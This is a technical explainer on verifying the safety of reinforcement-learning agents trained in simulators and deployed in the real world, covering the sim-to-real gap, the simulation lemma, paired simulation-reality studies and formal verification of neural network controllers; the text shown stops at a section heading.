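# Verifying the safety of a reinforcement learning agent in the real world after training in a simulator

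## Training in a simulator, acting in the real world

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. A program, called an agent, acts in an environment, receives a number that scores the result, and adjusts its behaviour to get higher scores. Engineers use the method to build controllers for walking robots, racing drones and robotic hands. They do most of the training in a simulator, an artificial environment where mistakes hurt nobody, and then deploy the trained agent in the real setting, called the target environment. The simulator never matches the target environment exactly. Verifying the agent's safety means establishing that it will avoid some specified harm in the target environment, even though most of the evidence about it comes from the simulator.

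### The agent, its policy and the cost limit

Suppose an agent drives a car behind another vehicle and must not hit it. The state at each moment consists of the speeds of both vehicles, the distance between them and the grip of the road surface. The agent can't access the state directly, so it chooses an action, such as how hard to brake, from observations such as camera images and radar readings. The world then moves to a new state, the agent receives a reward (more for steady progress, less for jerky driving), and the loop repeats many times a second.

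An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action from its observations. The policy is usually a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, and training changes those numbers to increase the total reward. Because nobody writes the rule by hand, people can't look up what the car will do in a new situation.

Reward alone is a poor way to express safety. If a crash merely subtracts points, enough fast driving can earn them back. Researchers therefore often keep a separate account, in which every unsafe event incurs a cost, and they fix a ceiling that the cost may not exceed. The mathematical name for this arrangement is a constrained Markov decision process ("Markov" because the next state depends only on the present state and action, and not on the earlier history). The problem to solve is

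$$\max_{\pi}\; J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)\le \ell ,$$

where π is the policy, J(π) the total reward it can expect over a run, J_C(π) the total cost it can expect, and ℓ the cost limit. Both totals usually give less weight to events further in the future. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, call a policy safe if it satisfies the inequality and unsafe if it does not, and much of the field does the same.

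This definition is narrower than the word's everyday meaning. Suppose only collisions have a cost, each collision costs 1, a drive ends at the first collision, and all moments count equally. The expected cost is then the probability of a collision per drive, and a limit of 0.001 allows an average of one collision per thousand drives. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) makes the same point with an industrial process whose temperature must stay below a maximum. The constraint limits the average cost over many runs but does not forbid any single overheating. Requiring that the process never overheat takes a different kind of property.

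The J_C that matters is also the one in the target environment. During training, engineers can measure only its simulated counterpart.

### Why the training happens in a simulator

Tangri and Calliess point out that an agent learning by trial and error in the real world must visit harmful states to learn to avoid them. In a simulator, a simulated car can hit the vehicle ahead repeatedly without hurting anyone, and an engineer can stage a rare emergency on demand and replay it.

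Speed and price are equally important reasons to train in a simulator. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) trained humanoid robots to walk in 15 minutes on a single graphics card that ran thousands of simulated robots in parallel. On hardware, each additional attempt requires a robot, an operator and someone to reset the scene.

Policies trained in simulation can work well on real robots. Figure's *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a walking controller for the company's Figure 02 robot, trained entirely in simulation on years' worth of walking data generated in a few hours. Figure then ran the network unchanged on ten physical robots. But the company cautioned that a policy trained this way is "guaranteed to work only on these simulated robots".

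*HuMBLE* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gave Boston Dynamics' Atlas R1 humanoid twenty walking and turning commands, once in simulation and once on the real robot, and compared how far it deviated from each. When commanded to walk forward at 2 metres per second, the robot settled 0.13 metres per second off target in simulation and 0.20 off in reality. For most commands the two errors were within 0.05 metres per second of each other, though the difference grew slightly for the most aggressive manoeuvres. This is good agreement on how accurately the robot follows commands, but the systematic tests of whether it falls, with shoves of up to 1,400 newtons, took place in simulation.

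Engineers call such a transfer "zero-shot" when they do no further training on the physical robot. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph by the Shanghai AI Laboratory's Physical Intelligence Team, notes that developers of a zero-shot policy may still have used real measurements to tune the simulator or to choose among several trained versions. Seo and colleagues describe ordinary practice as a cycle in which engineers train a policy, deploy it, discover a mismatch, correct the simulator and train again.

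### Domain randomization

Since no simulator gets every physical quantity right, engineers rarely train a policy on a single set of values. In domain randomization, they vary the uncertain quantities throughout training so that one policy has to cope with a range of floor friction, robot weights and motor response speeds. They hope the real world will then behave like one more variation. *PRIOR* (2026), a paper on a humanoid called the ZERITH Z1, lists typical ranges: a friction coefficient between 0.2 and 1.5, up to 5 kilograms added to or taken off the body, and a centre of mass shifted by up to 15 centimetres. Seo and colleagues also pushed their simulated robots every five to ten seconds, and every one to three seconds in a harder version.

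Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, credit the technique with contributing to some of the best-known results in robotics, including champion-level drone racing. It is much weaker as an argument for safety. Training usually maximises the average result over all the variations, so a policy can score well overall and still fail badly under one combination of conditions, such as a heavy load on a slippery floor. A parameter's real-world value may also lie in a part of the range that training almost never samples. According to *Physical AI*, very wide ranges tend to produce overly cautious policies without fixing the failures that occur in use. Changing the ranges also cannot add an effect that the simulator leaves out, such as the twisting of a cable.

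The monograph also describes how OpenAI trained a robotic hand to solve a Rubik's cube in 2019, using randomization ranges that widened automatically as the policy improved. In ten reported trials, the physical hand solved cubes that needed 15 face rotations six times and the hardest cubes, which needed 26, twice. Domain randomization makes a successful transfer more likely, but it doesn't by itself provide an estimate of that likelihood.

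### How the target environment differs

The difference between the simulator and the target environment is called the sim-to-real gap or, in many papers, the reality gap. Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish it from the performance gap, which is the difference in a given policy's results between the two environments. The distinction is useful because a robust policy can perform equally well in both environments despite a large sim-to-real gap, while a policy that has learned to exploit a quirk of the simulator may fail in the target environment even when the gap is small.

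The most obvious differences between the simulator and the real world are physical. A robot's motors deliver less force as the battery voltage drops, and simulators rarely model batteries, so a robot working near its limits may be weaker than it was in training. Parts also wear and heat up. The car may likewise have worn brake pads or drive on a wet road. Safeguards can add further differences, since engineers often confine a real robot with virtual walls that were not in the simulation.

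Differences in starting situations are easier to overlook. A simulated episode begins wherever the programmer decides, often with objects in exact positions and at preset speeds. If every simulated drive starts with the vehicle ahead at a comfortable distance, the record contains no cases where a driver cuts in eight metres ahead. Even situations that appear in both the simulator and the real world may occur at different rates. Statisticians use the term "distribution shift" for this kind of change between the data used for a check and the data encountered in actual use.

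In a simulator, the program can read any quantity exactly, but a real robot is limited to what its sensors measure. The humanoid in *Multi-Gait Learning for Humanoid Robots Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has no instrument that measures its forward speed directly, so its policy has to infer the speed from a short history of other readings. Simulators also tend to add simple, evenly spread noise to their sensor readings, whereas real errors come in clusters and depend on light, temperature and motion. For example, a low sun can blind a camera for several seconds.

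Simulated people usually follow fixed patterns with a few basic reactions, and Aljalbout and colleagues warn that a policy may exploit this simplified behavior. A car trained behind drivers who always brake smoothly may keep a distance that is safe behind them but too short behind a driver who brakes hard because a dog has run into the road.

Longer operation can make an agent less safe even if nothing else changes. Training episodes in the walking experiments by Seo and colleagues lasted at most 20 seconds, while a working robot may run for hours. In *Provable Sim-to-real Transfer in Continuous Domain with Partial Observations*, Hu, Zhong and colleagues (2022) proved an upper bound on the loss a policy can suffer from transfer in one class of simple systems. The bound grows with the square root of the task's length and holds if the real world is among the simulated variants. Risk also accumulates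 when a task is repeated. A collision risk of one in a thousand per drive becomes a risk of about 63 per cent of at least one collision over a thousand independent drives.

The last difference is in what counts as harm. *Physical AI* gives the example of a robot that inserts a part to the correct depth, which the simulator counts as a success even though the part would not hold in a real fixture. Similarly, the car's simulator might charge a cost only for touching the vehicle ahead. A policy that avoided that vehicle by braking hard enough to injure the passengers, or to make the car behind run into it, would then incur no cost.

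### Testing, proof, monitoring and estimation

People use "verified" loosely for several activities that support quite different statements. For the car they would be these:

| Activity | What an engineer may say afterwards |
|---|---|
| Testing | In these 10,000 simulated drives, the car never hit the vehicle ahead. |
| Formal verification | In every situation that the environment model allows, the car never hits the vehicle ahead. |
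| Monitoring | So far on this drive, the vehicle ahead has not braked harder than the proof assumes. |
| Statistical estimation | With 95% confidence, the car hits the vehicle ahead in fewer than one in a thousand drives of the kind sampled. |

Testing is most conclusive when it finds a failure, since a single crash proves that the policy can crash, at least in the simulator. Some methods deliberately search for a disturbance that will cause one. Ten thousand drives without a crash don't show that the policy is safe on other drives unless there is also an argument connecting the tested drives to the untested ones.

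Formal verification provides such an argument through mathematical proof. A proof can cover infinitely many situations at once and show that an unsafe event never happens, which an average cost cannot show. However, the proof is about an environment model, a mathematical description of the surroundings. For the car, this model would combine the arithmetic of braking distances with limits on how hard the vehicle ahead can brake and how large the sensor errors can be. The proof assumes these limits, so if one is false on a real road, the theorem no longer applies to the car, even though it is still true of the model.

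A monitor is a program that checks the running system and reports when a safety property or a premise fails. Its great advantage is that it works on the real car in real traffic, but it can check only what its sensors register on the current drive. It cannot prevent anything unless something else acts on its reports.

Statistical estimation uses a sample to draw conclusions about a larger population. Suppose the car completes 3,000 drives without a collision. If its true collision rate were one in a thousand or higher, it would have less than a 5% chance of doing this. An engineer can therefore declare "with 95% confidence" that the rate is below one in a thousand, which means that the procedure would wrongly pass a car at or above that rate less than 5% of the time. It does not mean that 95% of drives are safe, or that this particular car has a 95% chance of being safe. That chance would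 also depend on what one had reason to believe before the test.

The calculation assumes that the drives are independent and come from the same mix of conditions as later use. It also requires fresh data. If the engineers tried twenty policies and kept the one with the best record, that record partly reflects luck. *Physical AI* states that trials used to select a policy cannot certify it.

Three thousand simulated drives, moreover, support a conclusion only about simulated drives, so a conclusion about the road requires a sample of drives on the road. Stanford HAI, Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, says that road tests are the definitive check on a car's safety, but that they usually come at the end of the design process and carry the same risks to life that the researchers hoped to avoid.

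## Why passing tests in a simulator does not show safety in the target environment

### Two streets and one simulator

Suppose the car may end up on either of two streets. On Calm Street, other drivers react to it exactly as the simulated drivers do. On Nervous Street, they react the same way, except that they swerve when the car drifts slightly sideways before changing lanes. The simulator's programmers had never seen this reaction, so no simulated driver swerves. The policy is safe on Calm Street but unsafe on Nervous Street, because it sometimes makes the car drift this way.

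A simulated drive involves only the policy and the simulator, and both are the same whichever street the car is bound for. Ten thousand simulated drives therefore produce the same record in either case. Any rule that turns this record into a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" gives the same verdict for both streets, which is wrong for one of them. Adding randomness to the rule doesn't help. If it returns "safe" with probability p, it is wrong with probability p on Nervous Street and 1 − p on Calm Street, and these always add up to 1. Running more drives, setting a stricter pass mark or searching more cleverly for failures doesn't help either, because the results still don't depend on the street.

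Engineers need a premise that links the simulator to the street before they can treat a clean record in the simulator as evidence of safety on the street. One such premise is that real drivers react only in ways that simulated drivers do. This premise rules out Nervous Street, but the evidence for it has to come from real traffic.

Engineers usually check a simulator by running a policy both in it and on the road and comparing the results. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) explains why a match may prove little about the next policy. Suppose that one driving policy's simulated and real accident probabilities agree to within one in a billion. Engineers then switch to a policy that has a one in a hundred million chance of doing something odd that confuses human drivers and causes an accident. The simulator may well not reproduce the drivers' confusion, and the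 earlier comparison couldn't have revealed this because the first policy never did the odd thing. The simulator would then miss a risk ten times larger than the error that the comparison seemed to allow. The paper concludes that validating a simulator is as hard as validating the driving policy.

A policy with a single set of simulator results can differ in safety depending on the hardware that runs it. *Sim-to-real transfer for manipulation with zero-shot embodiment augmentation via mechanical compliance* (Hughes, 2026) describes an experiment at EPFL, the Swiss technical university in Lausanne, with a policy for picking up objects. The policy was trained with domain randomization in a simulator that contained only rigid bodies. The real robot then used it with a rigid gripper and, without retraining, with a compliant one that gives way on contact. With the table raised by 6 millimetres,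 safety stops occurred in 53.3% of attempts with the rigid gripper and 16.7% with the compliant one. The robot lifted the object in 36.7% and 63.3% of attempts respectively. The compliant gripper was safer even though it resembled the simulation less.

Adding a second simulator doesn't show that the first matches the real environment if both have the same omissions. *SimVerity* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents that operate smart-home devices, comparing simulated verdicts with camera recordings of real lamps. The simulator passed all 240 light trials, but the recordings showed 42 failures, each lasting less than a second. In a pilot test, the agent switched a lamp off and checked it a tenth of a second later. The simulator passed all five trials, but the recordings showed the lamp still lit in each. The study used lamps because switching one off late is harmless, which might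 not be true of a heater. A second simulator never disagreed with the first on any case that both covered, and only the physical measurements revealed their shared errors.

The gap between a simulator and reality varies with the real environment, so engineers cannot measure it in one environment and assume it holds in others. In *Test and Evaluation of Quadrupedal Walking Gaits through Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022) compared one simulator with the same four-legged robot walking in several real environments and had to determine a separate gap for each.

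### How small errors can add up

Suppose that engineers do have a suitable premise, namely a limit on how much the simulator and the target environment differ at each step. A theorem called the simulation lemma converts this into a limit on the error in the expected cost. Kearns and Singh introduced the lemma in 2002 in work on efficient exploration. In the form that Tangri and Calliess use, it gives

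$$\left|J_C(\pi)-\tilde J_C(\pi)\right|\;\le\;\frac{c_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\left(\varepsilon_0+\frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon_T}{1-\gamma}\right),$$

where J_C(π) is the policy's expected cost in the target environment and J̃_C(π) its expected cost in the simulator. The highest cost that a single step can incur is c_max. The discount factor γ, a number below 1, determines how quickly later events lose weight: a cost incurred after t steps is multiplied by γ^t. The other two numbers measure differences in probability on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no outcome in common). The number ε₀ compares the starting states. The number ε_T compares the states that follow when the same action is taken in the same state, averaged over the situations that the policy meets in the simulator.

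If c_max = 1, γ = 0.99 and the starting states are identical (ε₀ = 0), a policy that incurs the full cost at every step has a total cost of 100, the worst possible. Under the lemma, the simulated cost could be wrong by up to 9.9 if ε_T is 0.001, and by up to 99 if ε_T is 0.01. A policy could therefore have no cost in a simulator that differs from reality by one per cent per step, yet have almost the maximum cost in reality. An error of the same size in the starting states, ε₀ = 0.01, adds only 1 to the bound because each run has only one start.

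Transition errors matter so much because a longer horizon gives the real run more chances to depart from the simulated one, and a single departure can lead to penalties at every remaining step. With γ = 0.99, roughly the first hundred steps account for most of the discounted total, which is two seconds of operation at fifty decisions a second.

The worst case of 99 can occur. Suppose every drive starts on a patch of ice that the simulator treats as dry road. The simulated car drives off without incident, but the real car slides into a ditch and incurs the full cost at every step from then on. The simulator is completely wrong about the first step and right about every other situation the policy meets there. Since the first step carries one per cent of the total weight, ε_T is 0.01, and the real cost is 99.

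Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, rule out this example by assuming that the difference stays below the limit in every state, not just on average. They also correct an overcount in the usual proof, which counts the same probability as diverging again at each step, although a real run that has left the simulated one cannot leave it again. With the numbers above, their formula allows errors of 9.0 instead of 9.9, and 49.7 instead of 99. They construct a pair of environments that reach the new bound exactly, so lowering it further would require more assumptions.

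Most simulator errors do far less harm than the lemma assumes. It treats every departure from the simulator as the start of the highest-cost future possible, but a car that stops two centimetres further on than predicted usually just has two centimetres less room. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel out, and a policy that receives new observations many times a second can correct for many of them. The measure of difference is also crude, since it ignores how far apart two outcomes are. If both environments are fully predictable and the real car always stops one millimetre later than the simulated one, the two predictions have no outcome in common, so their difference at that step is 1, the same as if the real car had crashed. A large bound therefore means only that the simulated cost and the premise together don't rule out danger, which is not evidence that the policy is dangerous.

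Engineers cannot calculate ε_T without recordings from the target environment. ε_T is an average over the situations that a particular policy visits, so its value for one policy may be wrong for another.

### How training favours the simulator's errors

The lemma takes the policy as given, but reinforcement learning produces the policy by comparing a vast number of variations in the simulator and keeping those with the highest scores. A policy's simulated score equals its real score plus the simulator's error for that policy, so some variations score highly because they are good and others because the error inflates their scores.

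For example, the simulated tyres might grip too well when the wheels are turned sharply. The error would hardly matter with a cautious driver, who would rarely turn them that far at speed. But a policy that happens to do so gets round the bend faster and earns more reward, so training makes the manoeuvre more frequent. The car may end up depending on grip that real tyres don't have. A more thorough search for high-reward policies is more likely to find an error of this kind.

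Testing the finished policy on new simulated drives won't reveal the problem. New drives correct for a record that was good by chance, but the simulator's excessive grip is present in every drive.

Lobel and Parr show that the best policy in a faulty simulator can fall short of the policy that is best in the real environment by up to twice the error bound for a single policy. The factor of two arises because the simulator may both underestimate the policy that is really best and overestimate the one that training selects.

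The same concern applies to learned simulators. These "world models" are neural networks that predict what will happen next, often as video, and developers usually judge them by how realistic their output looks. *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (2026) argues that this realism is an average over many actions and gives no information about how the world reacts to any particular one. Developers should instead check whether the model correctly predicts the results of the actions that the policy under test selects. If further training changes which actions the policy selects, an earlier check may not cover the new ones.

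A policy can pass tests in a simulator by depending on a wrong physical value. For *SO-101 Bench*, Hickok (2026) built a detailed simulation of a real desk with a low-cost robot arm on it and ran the same policies in the simulation and on the real arm. The simulated bin was much heavier than the real plastic one, and a trial failed if the bin moved more than half an inch. One policy put a single object into the bin in nine out of nine simulated trials but in only three out of nine real ones. Hickok attributes the poor real results on the bin tasks largely to the lighter bin, which the arm easily displaced. These policies had learned by imitating human operators of the simulated arm, so training had never directly rewarded them for pushing against the bin. Reinforcement learning would have rewarded pushing if it had helped to complete the task sooner. Some training methods try to counter this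 by penalising actions whose results are uncertain, as discussed in the section on extending a guarantee by bounding the gap.

### What happens after a simulated episode would have ended

Programmers stop a simulated episode when the task is complete or the situation seems hopeless. This saves computing time, but the agent gains no experience of what happens afterwards, and the tests miss any harm that would have occurred then.

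*Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (van Hamersveld, Smeur and Kriachko, 2026) shows the effect in flight. The researchers trained a policy in a simulator to steer a small winged drone to within 3 metres of another aircraft using a camera. Each training episode ended as soon as the drone intercepted the aircraft, narrowly missed it, lost sight of it for more than four seconds or came within 10 metres of the ground.

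The researchers first flew the real drone at a stationary virtual target, which software drew into the camera's measurements. According to the onboard video, the drone passed through the target's position in five of six flights. In three of the flights, the drone manoeuvred aggressively after passing the target to try to bring it back into view. Training had rewarded the policy for keeping the target in view, but each simulated episode ended at a hit, so training never covered what the drone did next. A military interceptor would have exploded at that point, so the manoeuvre would matter mainly after a miss, but in a test flight it matters every time. Simulated episodes that end at a hit could not have revealed it, however many were run.

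Other failures came from differences within an episode. In eight attempts against a moving virtual target, the drone intercepted it four times and missed twice, and the crew aborted the other two attempts when the drone steered away. Van Hamersveld and colleagues think the program estimating the target's position had probably produced values far outside the range seen in training. In earlier flights, the policy received 10 to 20 sensor updates a second, although it had trained with 40 to 50. Against a real aircraft whose pilot took evasive action, the drone succeeded in three of six attempts. In simulation under moderately difficult conditions, it had succeeded in 83.3% of approaches from behind and 57.6% of head-on approaches. The flights were too few and their conditions too varied for a close comparison with the simulated rates, but they revealed kinds of failure that a simulated success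 rate doesn't describe.

### How well simulated results predict real ones

The arguments so far show how wrong a simulated result can be, but only paired trials can measure the typical error. Hickok cites a study of navigation robots by Kadian and colleagues (2020) as early work on this question. Most of the recent studies concern robot arms. Researchers build a simulated copy of a real scene, run several policies in both and compare the success rates. They often report a Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the paired rates follow a straight line and equals 1 for a perfect rising line. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) points out that this number can be unstable when the policies have similar real success rates, and that it doesn't directly measure whether the simulator ranks them correctly. Many studies therefore also report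 how well the two rankings agree.

Hickok tested five systems on the same 45 arrangements of objects, once in simulation and once on the real arm. Four were trained policies, and the fifth was a language model that wrote code to control the arm and used one of the four policies for grasping.

| System | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol with Galaxea 0.5 | 84% | 64% |
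| Galaxea 0.5 | 67% | 53% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 56% | 24% |
| π0.5 | 49% | 18% |
| MolmoAct2 | 24% | 16% |

The systems rank in the same order in both columns, but every success rate is higher in simulation than in reality, by 9 to 31 percentage points. In 57 paired trials, the system succeeded in simulation and failed in reality, while the opposite happened in 10. Zhan and colleagues use the term "false clearance risk" for the probability that a pass in simulation is followed by a failure in reality. Across Hickok's five systems, this risk was 45%, since 57 of the 126 simulated successes failed on the real arm.

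Hickok recommends reading simulated success rates as an upper limit on real ones. This fits the results from that desk, but other simulators underestimate real success. In *SimFoundry* (2026), a policy that stacked dishes in every real trial did so in only 34% of simulated ones, and another succeeded in 40% of real trials but in no simulated ones, although the simulation again ranked the policies correctly. *DREAM* (2026) reports simulated success rates 7 to 14 percentage points below the real ones, except in one case where they were equal. An engineer without real trials for comparison therefore can't know whether to adjust a simulated figure up or down.

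Some results are much better. In *WorldComposer* (2026), the simulated and real success rates of four kinds of policy on three tasks had a correlation of 0.91, and the simulated rates were close to the real ones. So a simulator can get success rates about right, as well as their order. But the researchers had to run real trials to learn this, and good agreement in one setting may not carry over to another. SIMPLER, a simulator for robot arms, had reported strong agreement with reality. According to Hickok, its ranking agreed only weakly with the real one when another team retested it against new real trials, as part of a study with 1,115 of them.

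Simulated trials can still add information once some real trials are available. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes SureSim, a method that combines many simulated trials with a few trials run both in simulation and in reality, and calculates a confidence interval for the real success rate. The simulated trials help more when simulated results closely predict real results in the paired trials. In a setting with low correlation, adding simulated trials made the estimate no more precise than using the real trials alone.

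### Why a correct ranking is not a safety level

Engineers often need a simulator only to rank policies. If a team has ten policies and time to test two on a real robot, a simulator that usually ranks the better ones highest is very useful. In *YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026), simulation picked the better of two policies in eight of nine comparisons, but its success rates were wrong by 31.4 percentage points on average. The paper states that neither measure can substitute for the other.

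When safety is defined by a cost limit, it depends on a policy's absolute cost, so a simulator can rank policies correctly and still pass unsafe ones. Suppose three driving policies have collisions in 1, 2 and 3 of every 10,000 simulated drives, and in 1, 2 and 3 of every 100 real ones. The ranking is the same in both settings, and the correlation between simulated and real rates is exactly 1. If the limit is one collision per thousand drives, all three policies pass in the simulator, but on the road even the best has a collision rate ten times the limit.

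A simulator's ranking of policies can support a conclusion about safety if a baseline policy is already known to meet the cost limit on the road. If the simulator correctly ranks policies by their real cost, any candidate with a lower simulated cost than the baseline also meets the limit. But the ranking must be right for that particular candidate, which training may have selected because the simulator underestimates its cost. The ranking must also be by cost. The robot-arm studies ranked policies by task success, and a policy that succeeds more often may also collide harder when it fails.

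An error of ten percentage points may be tolerable when choosing between agents with success rates of 50% and 80%, but it is a hundred times larger than a limit of one collision per thousand drives. The paired trials in these studies were too few to check a simulator at that scale, because a few dozen real runs will usually contain no event that rare. The section on statistical tests covers how many runs are needed.

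## What a formal proof about a trained agent assumes

A formal proof applies to a real car only if the car and the road behave as the environment model assumes. A simple braking rule shows what happens when they don't.

### A braking rule on a dry road and a wet one

Suppose the car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. A car that brakes steadily at a rate b from speed v stops after v²/(2b) metres. At 8 m/s², that is 400/16 = 25 metres. Ignoring reaction time, engineers could make the car brake fully as soon as the obstacle is 25 metres away. To prove this rule safe, they could argue that the remaining distance equals the stopping distance when braking begins, and both then shrink at the same rate, so the car has stopped by the time the remaining distance reaches zero.

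On a wet road where the car can brake at only 4 m/s², it needs 50 metres to stop. If it follows the same rule, it hits the obstacle at about 14 metres per second (51 km/h). The proof is still valid for cars that brake at 8 m/s², but that premise is false on the wet road, so the proof gives no assurance there.

This calculation applies to a hand-written rule. A neural network computes a trained policy's actions, so a proof about the policy must also account for the network.

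### Proofs about the network alone

The simplest kind of proof leaves out the surroundings. It needs the network Φ, a set 𝒳 of inputs and a set 𝒮 of forbidden outputs. In the notation of *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), the task is to show that

$$\Phi(x)\notin\mathcal S\quad\text{for every } x\in\mathcal X .$$

For the car, 𝒳 might contain every combination of a distance between 10 and 25 metres and a speed between 15 and 25 metres per second, and 𝒮 every output except "brake". A successful proof then shows that the network outputs "brake" whenever the measured distance and speed lie in these ranges. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known test case of this form called ACAS Xu. It consists of 45 networks that issue turn advisories to aircraft to prevent collisions,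 and ten properties to prove or refute. Each network has five inputs and 300 neurons (the small computing units that make up a network).

Since 𝒳 contains infinitely many inputs, a verification program, or verifier, passes the whole set through the network layer by layer. The simplest method tracks a lower and an upper limit for each quantity. With the ranges above, for example, speed minus distance must lie between −10 and 15. The resulting set contains every output the network can produce and usually some that it can't. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that this is enough for a proof, because if the enlarged set satisfies the property, so does the real network.

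The enlargement can also make a proof fail when nothing is wrong with the network. If x lies between 0 and 1, the simple method puts x − x between −1 and 1 instead of at 0, because it treats the two terms as unrelated. More elaborate shapes, such as zonotopes, keep track of these relationships. If the limits are still too loose, the verifier can split the problem into smaller cases and check each one, which is called branch and bound. The number of cases can grow exponentially with the size of the network. The general problem is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case.

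Camera images are harder to handle than distances and speeds, because nobody has a formula for "all images of a braking lorry". Properties of image networks therefore usually concern tiny changes to one image. One benchmark in the competition tests whether a network still recognises an object when the camera moves, but the movements are on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre. Another benchmark connects a network that steers a taxiing aircraft to a second network that generates camera images from the aircraft's position and heading. Engineers can then state properties in terms of position and heading, but a proof carries over to the real aircraft only if the generated images include those its camera would take.

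Even a proof about the network alone can fail on the real machine if the arithmetic differs. Computers round numbers, so the order of operations can change the result. In double-precision arithmetic, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. Hardware that runs many additions in parallel may change their order from one run to the next. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) warned that rounding could invalidate a verifier's guarantee. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and change their behaviour in response. All the verifiers they tested gave wrong limits for these networks, because verifiers analyse a network as if it computed with exact numbers.

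An attacker would have to plant such behaviour deliberately. In an ordinary network, rounding should matter mainly for inputs where two outputs are almost tied. Engineers can rule out the problem by including the hardware's arithmetic in the proof, or by running the network in fixed-point arithmetic, whose rounding errors have a known limit.

### What network verification costs in 2026

The networks in the 2026 competition had between a few hundred and 138 million parameters. Size alone is a poor guide to difficulty, because a verifier may handle a huge network if the input set is small. For example, some of the properties for the largest network involve changes to a single pixel.

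The competition report also includes a more demanding test on six image classifiers trained to be provably robust. α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the competition, had 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 properties and left 2,994 of them undecided, about 5%. For the hardest network, it left 14.33% undecided. That network classified 85.37% of the test images correctly, but for only 60.28% of the images could the verifier prove that the classification would stay correct after any change of up to 2/255 in each pixel's brightness. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are even harder to verify, and the competition's benchmark for them uses versions with only two or three layers.

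Verifiers that compute bounds without splitting the problem can handle much larger networks. *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports computing such bounds for a network with 13.6 million neurons. However, the bounds may be too loose to prove the property engineers care about.

Verifiers also have bugs. In the competition's main track, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 problems and had one result that the organisers counted as wrong or as lacking a required counterexample. The fourth-placed tool had 94 such results. Ladner and colleagues say a long-term goal is for verifiers to output proofs that a separate program could check.

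### Proofs about the network and its surroundings

The policies that control vehicles and drones in verification research are often tiny by these standards. They are still difficult to verify because proving anything about harm requires tracing how the network's actions affect the environment and how the environment then affects the network's next observations. This cycle is known as the closed loop.

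Reachability analysis can prove that a trained agent, such as one driving a car, avoids unsafe states for a fixed number of steps. Engineers supply the agent's network, a set of starting states, equations of motion with limits on any disturbance, and a set of unsafe states. A program calculates a set containing every state the car could be in after one step, uses that set to calculate the next, and so on. If none of the sets overlaps the unsafe states, the car avoids them for, say, 50 steps from any of the starting states, provided that it moves as the equations allow. If a set does overlap them, the result is inconclusive, because the overlap may consist of states that the car can't reach. The sets tend to include more of these unreachable states with each step.

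In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) call scalability the central obstacle to this kind of proof. They tested a new tool, CLIPPER, on 12 standard problems. The required property was true in eight of them, and CLIPPER proved it in six. For one of the six, a car with adaptive cruise control, CLIPPER took half a second to cover 50 steps, compared with 111 seconds for an older tool. CLIPPER failed on a drone with 12 state variables and on a docking spacecraft with only four, and none of the five other tools solved either problem. The researchers replaced continuous motion with discrete time steps, so the proofs don't cover what happens between steps.

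Training can make a policy easier to verify. *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wendl, Koller and colleagues, 2024) considers agents whose measurements can be wrong by up to a fixed amount. During training, the algorithm passes the whole set of possible measurements through the network and penalises a wide spread in the resulting actions. The networks had two hidden layers, with 64 and 32 neurons. Reachability analysis could verify these agents for measurement errors up to nine times as large as for agents trained by other methods. On a navigation task, one verifier needed 2 seconds for an agent trained this way and 423 seconds for a conventionally trained one. Four verifiers succeeded with the set-trained agent, but only two with the conventional one.

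The gain came with some loss of performance, as one version of the simulated drone took longer to reach its target height. The method also didn't extend the proofs to more realistic simulators. Wendl and colleagues could test an agent in MuJoCo, a physics simulator common in robotics, but existing verifiers could not handle MuJoCo's dynamics.

### Certificates for drives of any length

A car that is safe for 50 steps might crash on the 51st. A barrier certificate removes this limit. It is a function B that assigns a number to every state s and satisfies three conditions:

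$$\begin{aligned}
&B(s)\ge 0 &&\text{for every starting state } s,\\
&B(s)<0 &&\text{for every unsafe state } s,\\
&B(s)\ge 0 \;\Rightarrow\; B(s')\ge 0 &&\text{for every state } s' \text{ that can follow } s .
\end{aligned}$$

The car starts with B at zero or above, and no step can take B below zero, so the car never reaches an unsafe state. For the braking rule, B can be the distance to the obstacle minus v²/(2b). On the wet road the third condition fails, because the car slows down too gradually and B becomes negative during braking.

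A Lyapunov function is a similar tool for proving stability. Its value, like a measure of energy, falls at every step until the system settles at its target, so a drone that starts with a value below a certain level stays below it.

Finding a suitable function by hand is difficult for complicated systems, so researchers often train a second neural network to serve as the certificate. A verifier must then check the conditions over the whole range of states, including those not visited in training. The certificate problems in the 2026 competition have only two to six state variables. For one of these problems, a drone with six variables, the developers replaced the equations of flight with a small neural network trained to approximate them, to make the problem easier for verifiers. A proof of stability for this problem applies to the approximation, and extending it to the drone would require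 a limit on the approximation's error. The section on shields and backup controllers covers control barrier functions, which use the same idea to correct actions during operation.

### A theorem about two cars

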